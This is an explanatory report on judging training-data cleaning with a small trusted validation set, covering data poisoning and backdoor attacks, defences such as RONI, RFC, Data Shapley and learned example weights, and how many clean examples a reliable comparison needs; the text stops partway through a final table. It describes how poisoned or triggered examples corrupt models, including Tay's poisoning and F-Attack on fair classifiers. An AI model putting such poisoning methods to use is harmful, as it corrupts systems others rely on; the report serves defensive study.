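# Judging data cleaning by a small clean validation set: how much clean data is needed, and what happens when it is corrupted

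## What is the clean validation set assumption?

In machine learning, data cleaning means removing or correcting bad training examples before a model learns from them. Many cleaning methods assume that whoever does the cleaning already has a small set of examples known to be good, and can use it to decide which other examples to remove. This is the clean validation set assumption. It matters most when someone has planted some of the bad examples to make the model misbehave.

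Suppose a team wants to train an image classifier on 50,000 labelled examples, some bought from a vendor and some scraped from the web. It suspects that an outsider tampered with a few of them. It also has 300 examples that it trusts because its own staff collected and labelled them. The team can remove a suspicious group from the 50,000, retrain the model, and count how many of the 300 the new model gets right. If the count goes up, the group was probably harming the model.

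Gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive. Many organisations cannot afford it and use outside sources they cannot vouch for, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) notes. Better data can also be too expensive to buy. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) cites eight-figure licensing deals for curated text and images.

The example involves two of the three sets that machine learning practice keeps separate. The model learns from the training set. The validation set is kept out of training and used to choose between versions of the model. The test set is also kept out, and ideally nobody uses it until the end, when it gives an estimate of how well the chosen model will do. Validation and test sets can look identical, but they differ in how they are used. This matters because a score that has influenced the choice of a model is no longer a neutral measurement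 of that model.

A validation set is ordinarily a random slice of the same data as the training set. That would not help the team much, since a random slice of their 50,000 examples would contain about the same share of tampered examples as the rest. They need a validation set from a more trustworthy source. A *clean validation set* is one that its owner assumes to be free of errors and tampering. Security researchers also use the broader term *base set* for any trusted clean examples given to a defence, however it uses them. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) observe in *META-SIFT* that most defences against tampered data assume a base set and that few papers discuss whether the assumption is reasonable.

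### What the cleaning is up against

Some bad examples are honest mistakes, such as a tired annotator's wrong label. Others are *poisoned examples*, which an attacker inserted or altered to change what the model learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says such attacks are hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists real ones. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and the company took it down less than a day after launch. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

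An attacker may need to control very little of the data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that controlling 0.01% of a web-scale image collection would have been enough to cause a misclassification of the attacker's choosing. In a set of 50,000, that share is five examples, though the proportion may not hold for a set so much smaller.

Poisoning attacks can be sorted by what the attacker changes. In *label flipping*, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by labelling a picture of a cat "dog". In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker alters the inputs slightly and the labels stay correct. Attackers do this when they cannot control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus engines supply the label. Some attacks change both inputs and labels.

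Poisoning attacks also differ in their effect on the finished model. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything. A *targeted* attack aims at one or a few inputs and leaves the model's other answers unchanged. A *backdoor attack* makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

For the team with 300 trusted examples, an attack's effect matters more than its method. Indiscriminate damage tends to show up as extra mistakes on the 300. Targeted and backdoor damage may not show up, because the attacker's chosen input is probably not among the 300 and the trigger certainly should not be. Han and colleagues describe the same problem for monitoring in general, since overall accuracy looks normal under both targeted and backdoor attacks.

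### Three jobs for a clean set

Papers that assume clean data may use it to judge, to guide or as a reference, and the requirements for the data depend on the use.

The team in the example uses its clean set for judging. Somebody proposes a *candidate removal*, which is a group of training examples to delete. The *validation score* measures how well a model trained without that group performs on the clean set. In the simplest version, the score is plain accuracy. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence that works this way, called Robust Fair Classification (RFC), for classifiers that must treat groups of people comparably. RFC retrains the model without each suspected group of training examples and tests the result on a clean validation set.

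A clean set that guides takes part in the training itself. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, gave every training example a weight and recomputed the weights at each step. The calculation uses gradients, which describe how a small change in the model's parameters would change its loss (its error, roughly) on a given example. Up to scaling, the weight of training example *i* is

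$$w_i \propto \max\Big(0,\ \nabla f_i \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla f_j^{v}\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on that example and $f_j^{v}$ is the loss on the *j*-th of *m* clean examples. If learning from example *i* would push the parameters in the direction that also helps on the clean examples, the product is positive and the example counts. If it would push them the opposite way, the weight is zero for that step. Training takes about three times as long as usual, which is far cheaper than retraining from scratch for every candidate removal.

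Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this kind of reweighting for very wide neural networks and classes that are easy to tell apart. They found that early in training, the weights of mislabelled examples fall to zero and stay there. But the signal from the clean examples depends on the model still making errors on them, so once it fits them closely, the mislabelled examples can regain weight. Ren and colleagues, like much of this literature, call their clean examples a "validation set", even though the model is in effect learning from them.

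As a reference, the clean set shows what good data look like, and the defence compares the rest with it. No retraining is necessary. Zhu and colleagues score a training input $x_i$ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(v_j, x_i)\ -\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} k(x_j, x_i)$$

where $k$ measures similarity, the $v_j$ are the *n* clean examples and the $x_j$ are the *N* training examples. The score is the input's average similarity to the clean data minus its average similarity to the other training data, so a low score marks an input of a sort that is common in the suspect data and rare in the clean data. Since this formula ignores labels, Zhu and colleagues add a term from a classifier trained on the clean set, which estimates how plausible each label is.

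Han and colleagues object that a reference set containing only clean data shows only what is normal, so a defence built on it has to flag everything unusual. They prefer to include a few confirmed poisoned examples. That seems right when an investigator has such examples, but a team that only suspects tampering usually has none.

The rest of this report is mainly about using the clean validation set to judge data cleaning. This measures whether the model gets better, which is what the team cares about, while similarity scores and gradients are only proxies for that. But it relies heavily on one number computed from a few hundred examples.

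### Reject On Negative Impact

The idea of judging training data this way goes back at least to work on spam filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from a user's past mail which words suggest spam. They showed that an attacker could ruin the filter by sending spam full of ordinary words, which it would then learn to treat as signs of spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the most effective of the word lists they tried in practice caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

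Their remedy was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. (NIST's taxonomy expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", which is a mistake.) It measures what each message does to the filter before letting the filter learn from it:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the pool of mail the filter already has. Do this five times.
2. For each draw, train the filter on the 20 messages alone, and again on the 20 plus the message in question.
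3. Count how many more of the 50 validation messages the second filter gets wrong, and average over the five draws.
4. Reject the message if the average damage is large.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the vocabulary attack. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these values caught every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam. The experiment was small, and they called it preliminary.

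The tiny training sets probably explain much of this result. A message containing tens of thousands of words can dominate a filter trained on only 20 others, but a single message among 10,000 would have very little effect. This is one reason later methods for full-sized training sets, including RFC, evaluate whole groups of examples.

By 2010 the group had refined the procedure to use 100 training and 100 validation messages per draw, and to set the rejection threshold by measuring how much harmless messages shift the filter. RONI again rejected every vocabulary attack, but it also rejected about 3% of harmless messages. With RONI, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, though it did better on spam. Training took roughly a hundred times as long.

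RONI did badly against a different attack, in which the attacker tries to make the filter block a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, by filling spam with words likely to appear in it. The 2008 version could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam. The later version caught 7% of them when the attacker could guess little of the email, rising to 25% when the attacker knew all of it. Nelson and colleagues explain that the attack affects a future email, which the validation messages may not resemble.

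### Why defenders assume it, and what it costs

One argument for having some clean data, made by Ren and colleagues, is that two common rules of thumb contradict each other. The usual way to deal with wrong labels is to distrust examples on which the model does badly, since they are more likely to be errors. But a model also does badly on classes it has seldom seen, and the usual way to deal with rare classes is to emphasise those examples. When a training set has both problems, the loss alone cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one of a rare class. Ren and colleagues argue that the problem is "inherently ill-defined" without some unbiased standard, which a small clean set provides.

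A clean validation set is also practical, because the team can check whether removing examples improved the model without knowing how the attacker worked. The set can apparently be small. Zeng and colleagues report that for some defences, a set less than 1% the size of the training data is enough. For the team's 50,000 examples, that means under 500, which a few people could photograph and label themselves.

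For other kinds of data, the same few hundred examples are expensive. Severi, Boboila and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, contrast images and text, which crowd workers can check fairly cheaply, with security data, which needs an expert for each verdict. A malware analyst may take half a minute to judge an easy file and an hour and a half to judge a hard one. The quick verdicts rely heavily on antivirus engines' reports, so they are hardly an independent check on data those engines labelled. Even images are no longer cheap to check if they may contain clean-label poisoning, because a glance will not reveal an alteration designed to be invisible. Han and colleagues note that the cost of careful checking then grows in proportion to the size of the set.

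Automation has begun to take over some of this work. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an AI agent that takes software apart and decides whether it is malicious. On public sets of Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious, and it found 83% of the malicious files present. A harder trial used about 4,000 files that would normally have gone to human experts. ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent* reports that about nine in ten of the files flagged in that trial were malicious, but that the agent found only 26% of the malware. For assembling a clean set, the share of malware found needs to be high, because the files that pass inspection must be harmless. These results date from 2025, and newer agents may well do better.

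### Four claims in one

A team that judges removals by a clean validation set assumes four things about the set: that it is large enough, that it has not been overused, that it resembles the data the model will be used on, and that it is clean. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

The size of the validation set matters because the score is a count of correct answers. With 300 examples, each answer changes the score by a third of a percentage point, so two candidate removals whose true effects differ by half a point may be separated by only one or two lucky answers. Nelson and colleagues could manage with 50 validation messages because a single attack message caused about seven of them to be misclassified. Few removals from a large training set will change the score that much.

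Over-use comes from scoring many candidate removals on the same validation set. A team that tries 200 removals and keeps the one with the best score has selected partly for a good removal and partly for one that happened to suit those 300 examples. This happens even if nobody tampers with the data, and the team can't tell from the winning score alone how much of it is luck.

The validation set must also resemble the data the finished model will handle. Ren and colleagues require their clean examples to be consistent with how the model will be evaluated, which is harder to arrange than to state. If the team's staff took all 300 photographs in daylight, removing every night-time picture from the training set could look harmless or even helpful. RONI has trouble with the attack on a single future email for the same reason. The validation messages could be numerous and genuine and still contain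 nothing like the email under attack.

A validation set is often assumed to be clean because of where the data came from, more than because anyone inspected it. RONI drew its validation messages from mail the filter already had, which is safe only if the attack had not yet begun. Accidental errors get in just as easily. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports an attempt to clean a set of 870,514 apps in which no removal improved the model's measured performance. The paper gives other main reasons for this, but also notes that the test labels came from the same collection process as the training labels and contained the same errors, so a model that stopped reproducing those errors would score lower. For deliberate tampering, Zeng and colleagues found that poisoning less than 1% of the base set could be enough to cripple some defences.

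Meeting one of the claims also uses up budget needed for the others. The team could make its set ten times larger in an afternoon by adding examples from the scrape. This would help with size and probably with resemblance, but it would also bring in the contamination that the set is supposed to expose.

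## How does a defence use a validation score to decide what to remove?

RFC retrains the model without each suspected group of training examples in turn, then deletes the group whose removal gives the best validation score.

Xu and colleagues also designed F-Attack, an attack on fair classifiers. The attacker inserts new training examples and chooses their features, but may not place them too far from the average of the class they are labelled with. Within that limit, F-Attack searches for the examples on which a fair classifier would have the largest loss, so that a model trained on the poisoned data ends up either inaccurate or unfair. Defences that search each class for outliers tend to miss the inserted examples because they look fairly ordinary for their class. The examples stand out more when compared with clean examples that have the same label and belong to the same group of people,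 and RFC builds on this observation.

### How RFC finds its candidates

RFC first splits the training data by label and group. Adult, one of the paper's two datasets, consists of census records for predicting whether a person has a high income. With two labels and two sexes, it splits into four subgroups, such as women with high incomes. In each subgroup, RFC does the following:

1. Subtract the subgroup's average from every example, so that the data are centred on zero.
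2. Find the direction in which the centred examples are most spread out. Mathematically, this is the top right singular vector *v* of the centred data matrix.
3. Compute each example's position along that direction, $q_i = (x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot v$.
4. Propose two candidate removals: the examples above the 90th percentile of these positions, and the examples equally extreme in the opposite direction.

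In a subgroup of 1,000 examples, each candidate removal therefore contains about 100. A cluster of planted examples should stretch the subgroup towards itself, so the direction of greatest spread should point roughly along the line from the clean examples to the planted ones. RFC proposes both ends because the spread alone doesn't show which end is the planted one.

Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case. Suppose that the clean examples in a subgroup follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation at most σ in any direction. Suppose also that they outnumber the planted examples *K* to one, and that the centre of the planted examples lies a distance γσ from the centre of the clean ones. Then the average of $q_i^2$ is larger for planted than for clean examples by at least

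$$\left(\frac{K-1}{K+1}\,\gamma^2-(K+1)\right)\sigma^2$$

With ten clean examples for every planted one, this is positive once the planted examples are centred about 3.7 standard deviations away. The theorem gives no guarantee when they are closer, but the paper argues that planted examples so close to the clean data can do only limited harm.

The theorem does not help RFC choose between subgroups. Every subgroup has a most extreme tenth, and in subgroups that the attacker never touched, that tenth is just unusual people. Only the validation score keeps RFC from removing them.

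### The score

For each candidate removal, RFC trains a fair classifier on the remaining data and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - \sum_{j} \lambda\,(g_j - \tau)^+$$

on the clean validation set. The sum runs over the groups of people. The fairness gap $g_j$ measures how differently the model treats group *j*. In the main experiments it is based on the *true positive rate*, the share of truly positive cases that the model labels positive. On Adult, that is the share of people with high incomes whom the model identifies as such. The tolerance τ is the largest gap that goes unpunished. The superscript + means that a negative number counts as zero, so a model gains nothing from being fairer than the tolerance requires. Finally, λ sets the price of unfairness relative to accuracy. Xu and colleagues use λ = 3, so each percentage point by which one group exceeds the tolerance costs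 as much as three points of accuracy.

This example uses two invented candidate removals, A and B, with τ = 0.05. The gap is the distance between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, and the validation set contains equal numbers of high-income women and men.

| | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate, women | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| True positive rate, men | 0.78 | 0.76 |
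| True positive rate, overall | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gap for each group | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Penalty | 3 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.12 | 0 |
| Score | 0.70 | 0.80 |

RFC would delete A if it used accuracy alone, but with the penalty it chooses B by a wide margin, even though the two models' gaps differ by only four percentage points. Small changes in the true positive rates can therefore outweigh everything else in the score. This is a problem because these rates depend on only part of the validation set and are noisier than accuracy.

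### One round of RFC

On Adult, a round has 2 labels × 2 groups × 2 directions = 8 candidate removals. The other dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants in three racial groups, so a round has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. RFC carries out the candidate removal with the highest score, then computes new directions and candidates from the remaining data for the next round.

As written, the algorithm never compares its best candidate with deleting nothing, although Xu and colleagues describe it as testing whether a removal improves the model. It ranks the 8 or 12 candidates against each other and deletes the top one, even if every removal made the model worse. Given perfectly clean data, it would delete about a tenth of some subgroup in every round. If the four subgroups were equally large, ten rounds would remove about a fifth of the training set. An obvious fix would be to score the current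 training set too and stop when no removal beats it, although chance errors in the scores would still let some bad removals through.

How much this matters depends on the number of rounds, which the paper does not state. It also does not state the size of the validation set, so a reader cannot judge how reliable the selection was.

More models are also scored than 8 per round suggests, because Xu and colleagues train classifiers with various settings for how strictly to enforce fairness and pick the setting by the same validation score. They tune the competing defences on it too. This is a fair comparison, but all the methods then benefit from a clean validation set, including those that would not otherwise need one.

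### How well RFC works

The table shows some results on Adult. Each cell gives test accuracy, then fairness, which is one minus the difference between the two sexes' true positive rates. The fairness target was at least 0.95. SEVER is an earlier defence that repeatedly trains the model and flags examples with unusual gradients. In these F-Attack rows, the attacker assigned every planted example to the female group.

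| Training data | No defence | SEVER | RFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.817 / 0.963 | 0.812 / 0.960 | 0.811 / 0.959 |
| F-Attack, 10% | 0.769 / 0.966 | 0.778 / 0.945 | 0.803 / 0.950 |
| F-Attack, 15% | 0.686 / 0.953 | 0.765 / 0.952 | 0.800 / 0.963 |
| 20% of labels flipped | 0.800 / 0.968 | 0.803 / 0.960 | 0.796 / 0.966 |
| 20% of group attributes flipped | 0.804 / 0.951 | 0.803 / 0.944 | 0.802 / 0.965 |

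At 10% poisoning, F-Attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy by almost five percentage points. SEVER recovers about one of those points, and RFC recovers more than three. When the attacker assigns the planted examples to the male group instead, most of the damage is to fairness, which falls to 0.804 without a defence. RFC raises it to 0.952 and also improves accuracy slightly.

One of the tables of 10% results probably contains a copying error. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues repeat the experiment with a different method of training fair classifiers. For F-Attack and a related attack, the 10% figures for no defence and for RFC are identical to the original ones to three decimal places in every column, which is very unlikely with two different training methods. The 15% results do differ between the methods, and they favour RFC with both. With the second method, accuracy is 0.700 without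 a defence, 0.775 with SEVER and 0.796 with RFC.

RFC does not always do better than no defence. With 20% of labels flipped, the model trained with RFC is less accurate than the undefended model, and both meet the fairness target, so the undefended model is better by RFC's own formula. The same is true with 20% of group attributes flipped. With 10% of attributes flipped, RFC lowers accuracy by 0.7 points but raises fairness from just below the target to well above it. These simple corruptions did little damage, but RFC still had to delete some data. On clean data, it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points.

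Xu and colleagues also tested RFC against a variant of F-Attack designed to evade it. The variant limits how far planted examples may lie from the centre of their subgroup, which is the distance RFC checks. RFC still works against it, but the limit in the main experiments was loose. The data have 20 features, each scaled to a standard deviation of one, so a typical record lies about 4.5 units from the centre, and the attacker was allowed 9. With a limit of 6 and 10% poisoning, RFC raised fairness from 0.723 to 0.961 but lowered accuracy from 0.811 to 0.783. RFC no longer improves both measures in this case, but the trade is a good one if the fairness target is binding.

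The tables have no error bars, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. On COMPAS, RFC reaches an accuracy of 0.661 on clean data and 0.685 when 10% of the group attributes are wrong. Corrupting the data is unlikely to have helped, so differences of two points probably occur by chance. The effects of F-Attack on Adult are much larger than that.

### Scoring examples one at a time

RFC needs a method for proposing groups before the validation set can be of any use. Another approach is to give every training example a value of its own and remove those with the lowest values. The simplest such value is *leave-one-out*:

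$$\phi_i = V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Here *D* is the training set and *V* is the validation score of a model trained on the set in brackets. A negative value means the model does better without example *i*.

Leave-one-out misses examples that duplicate each other. If an attacker plants the same harmful example twice and one copy is enough to do the damage, removing either copy changes nothing, and both get a value of zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed *Data Shapley* as a better measure. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. An example's value is the average change in the validation score when it joins a subset of the other training examples:

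$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Dividing by the binomial coefficient gives every subset size the same total weight. Equivalently, suppose the *n* training examples are added one at a time in a random order, and the model is retrained after each one. An example's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

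*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with three contributors of data, which works equally well with three training examples. The validation set contains equal numbers of three kinds of question. Examples 1 and 2 each teach the model to answer the first two kinds, and example 3 teaches it to answer the third. So the score is 2/3 with example 1, example 2 or both, 1/3 with example 3 alone, and 1 with example 3 and at least one of the others.

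Leave-one-out gives examples 1 and 2 a value of 1 − 1 = 0, since each can stand in for the other, and example 3 a value of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Anyone who deleted both "worthless" examples would see the score fall from 1 to 1/3. For Data Shapley, there are six orders to average:

| Order | Added by example 1 | Added by example 2 | Added by example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
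| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Examples 1 and 2 now share the credit for what they both teach. But Wang and colleagues use this case to criticise Data Shapley. If each example instead taught the model a different kind of question, the values would still be 1/3 each, and it wouldn't matter which two examples one kept. In the original case, keeping 1 and 2 gives a score of 2/3, while keeping 1 and 3 gives a perfect score. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose which pair to keep.

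They prove that if nothing is known about how the score depends on the training data, no rule based only on Shapley values can be relied on to pick the better of two training sets more often than guessing would. The same is true of leave-one-out values. This is a worst-case result, and cleaning is often easier. Keeping the examples with the highest Shapley values is the best possible choice if the number of clean examples is known and if swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the training set. Mislabelled data often nearly meet the second condition.

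Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three training sets of 1,000 to 3,000 examples, computed Data Shapley and leave-one-out values on 1,000 held-out examples, and inspected the training data starting from the lowest value. Data Shapley found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with one of the three models and was close to random with the other two, probably because a single example barely changes the score, so most of the leave-one-out values are zero or noise. RONI is unsuitable for large training sets for the same reason.

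Another of their experiments resembles the situation of a team with scraped images and a few trusted ones. They collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion through an image search and valued them using 400 pictures taken and labelled by specialists. They then deleted every picture with a negative value and weighted the rest by their values. Accuracy on another 400 specialist pictures rose from 29.6% to 37.8%, a clear improvement, though the model was still wrong most of the time.

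The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Leave-one-out on 50,000 training examples takes 50,000 retrainings, compared with 8 for a round of RFC on Adult. Exact Shapley values would require training a model on every possible subset of the examples. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by sampling random orders, and they stop following an order once the score is within sampling error of the score for the full training set, because the effect of later additions would be indistinguishable from noise. They also have a faster version that updates the model once per example instead of retraining it. For classifiers that copy the labels of the nearest training examples, researchers can compute exact values without any retraining, and they often use this shortcut. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that, in that setting, adding noise to the validation inputs shrinks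 the values towards zero.

### Learning a weight for every example

Deleting an example amounts to giving it a weight of zero in training and leaving the others at one. Finding the best set of zeros and ones is computationally intractable in general, even for linear models. If the weights can take any value from zero upwards, the problem becomes smooth, and gradients can guide the search. It then has two levels:

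$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j^{v}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

The lower level (the first line) is ordinary training, which finds the model parameters θ that minimise the weighted loss on the *N* training examples for given weights $w_i$. The upper level finds the weights whose resulting model has the smallest average loss on the *m* clean examples. The upper level uses loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

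Solved literally, this would mean training a model to completion for every setting of the weights that one wanted to try. Ren and colleagues avoid this by looking only one step ahead. At each step of training they take a small batch of examples, give each a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$, and consider the parameters that a single update with step size α would produce:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

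The method then computes how fast the clean loss would fall if $\epsilon_i$ rose slightly above zero. By the chain rule, this rate is α times the product of gradients in the weight formula given earlier. The method scales the resulting weights to sum to one and recomputes them at each step, so it never permanently removes an example.

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a very small neural network, trained to turn an example's current loss into a weight between zero and one. The clean examples now have to determine only the network's few hundred parameters instead of one weight for each of perhaps a million training examples. When Shu and colleagues corrupted labels at random, the weight fell as the loss rose, so examples that the model fitted poorly counted for less. When some classes were rare, the weight rose with the loss. On a million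 clothing pictures with labels taken from sellers' descriptions, it first rose and then fell. These curves match rules of thumb that people had previously chosen by hand. For the clothing data, 7,000 clean pictures were enough to find a suitable combination of those rules, and accuracy was 73.7%, against 68.9% for ordinary training.

Much of such a gain can come from something other than the clean examples. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with 40% of the labels replaced at random. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy, and Ren and colleagues' method, with 1,000 clean pictures, reached 86.9%. They also tried random weights, which use no clean data, and got 86.1%. They suggest that random weights keep the model from memorising wrong labels. Shu and colleagues report 89.3% on the same kind of test, so their clean pictures probably contributed,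 although their comparison does not include random weights.

The clean data matter more when the wrong labels all name the same class. In another test, Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the labels to a single class. Random weights gave 69.5% accuracy, and their method gave 86.7% with only ten clean pictures per class. Stopping ordinary training early and then training briefly on the same clean pictures did nearly as well, at 85.2%.

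A defence that gives training data weights needs a cut-off to decide what to remove. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to rate pieces of text by how much they help a language model on held-out data, then discards the lowest-rated share of each batch. The best share, found by trying several, was the same for models of 50 million to a billion parameters but differed between datasets. For the poorest of the three datasets, filtering cut the computation needed to match an ordinary billion-parameter model by as much as 46.6%. However, the held-out data came from the same source as the training data, and nobody checked it separately. The method therefore learns which text helps a model predict more text of the same kind. If an attacker had poisoned the source, the text the model is meant to predict would include poisoned text.

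Learned weights can also be a poor guide to removal even when the optimisation works as intended. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, studied a common objective that gives each example a usefulness score and maximises the weighted average of these scores. An example gains weight only if it scores above the current average. As the best examples gain weight, the average rises and more examples fall below it and lose weight, until almost all the weight is on the single most useful example.

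Du and colleagues tested this on a mixture of two parts mathematics problems and one part unsafe text, flagging the lowest-weighted third of the examples. The flags became more accurate at first, but accuracy fell to about 60% with further training. When they trained the network to predict each example's usefulness separately, accuracy reached 98% and stayed high. Under the original objective, an example may get a weight near zero only because another example was more useful, so a low weight alone does not justify removing it.

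## How many clean examples are needed to compare two removals?

A few hundred clean examples can be enough to show that one removal beats another by about three percentage points, provided the two resulting models agree on almost every example. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,000. The effect of removing a single training example is usually too small to detect with a clean set of any practical size.

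These figures are for ideal conditions, where the score is plain accuracy, the team fixes its list of candidates before scoring any of them, and the validation examples are clean and drawn independently from the data the model will handle.

### The error in one score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is *p*. Each validation example then scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and a score of this kind has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent examples divides the variance by *n*, so the typical error of the measured accuracy, its standard error, is

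$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time:

| Validation examples | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 |
| 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | ±0.8 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. With the 300 trusted images from the earlier example, the standard error is 2.3 points, so two equally good models could easily score 78% and 82% if each were tested on a different set of 300 images.

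### A guarantee for the best of several

A team that picks the highest of several scores needs all of them to be roughly right at once. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a single score is badly off. For a model chosen without looking at the validation set, the probability that its score misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With *k* candidates, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is called the union bound. Setting the sum $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for *n* gives

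$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If every score is within ε of the candidate's true accuracy, the candidate with the highest score has a true accuracy at most 2ε below that of the best candidate. The gap can reach 2ε only if the chosen candidate's score is ε too high and the best candidate's score is ε too low.

A round of RFC on Adult has eight candidates. For δ = 0.05, about 1,150 examples are enough for ε = 0.05, and about 28,800 for ε = 0.01. The larger set would guarantee a winner within two points of the best, but it is more than half the size of the team's entire training set. Extra candidates require few additional examples, because *k* appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 8 candidates to 200 raises the requirement at ε = 0.05 from about 1,150 to about 1,800. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) finds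 the same slow growth when a validation score is used to choose how much synthetic data to add to each group. These results all assume that the candidates do not depend on earlier scores, but in RFC's later rounds they do.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that a small validation set is reliable for choosing models. They calculate that with 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, a model's true accuracy is at most 4.8 points below its score. (Their validation labels contain errors, but the calculation is the same for clean ones.) This bound applies only to one model fixed in advance. For eight candidates whose scores may be too high or too low, the margin grows to 6.1 points, so the top-scoring model could be 12 points less accurate than the best one.

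The guarantee is also pessimistic. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares selection by score to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. The more poor archers there are, the more likely one is to get lucky. But Seldin adds that the number of candidates can be a misleading measure of this risk, because similar candidates tend to be lucky together. Models trained on almost the same data are very similar, and a comparison can use that similarity.

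### Scoring both models on the same examples

Training without candidate removal A gives model A, and training without B gives model B. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 validation examples:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 785 | 15 |
| Model A wrong | 25 | 175 |

Model A scores 80% and model B scores 81% on the same 1,000 examples. Both models are right or both are wrong on 960 of them, and these don't affect the difference in scores, however hard or easy they are. The difference comes only from the other 40, whose share of the total is the *disagreement rate* *d*, here 4%.

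Score each example +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is B's gain *g*, and their variance is *d* − *g*². The standard error of the measured gain is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

or 0.63 points in this case. If A and B had answered separate sets of 1,000, it would have been 1.77 points.

The usual standard for planning a comparison has two parts. If there is no true difference, the test should report one at most 5% of the time. If there is a true difference of the size that matters, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The first part requires a measured gain of at least 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar four times in five, the true gain must be about 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.80. Solving for *n* gives

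$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2\,(d-g^2)}{g^2}$$

With a disagreement rate of 4% and a true gain of one point, about 3,100 examples suffice if both models are tested on the same examples. Separate sets would need almost 25,000 examples each. The reduction is smaller when the models have less in common. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on public benchmarks and found that testing both models on the same examples typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15.

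| True gain | 4% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12,600 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
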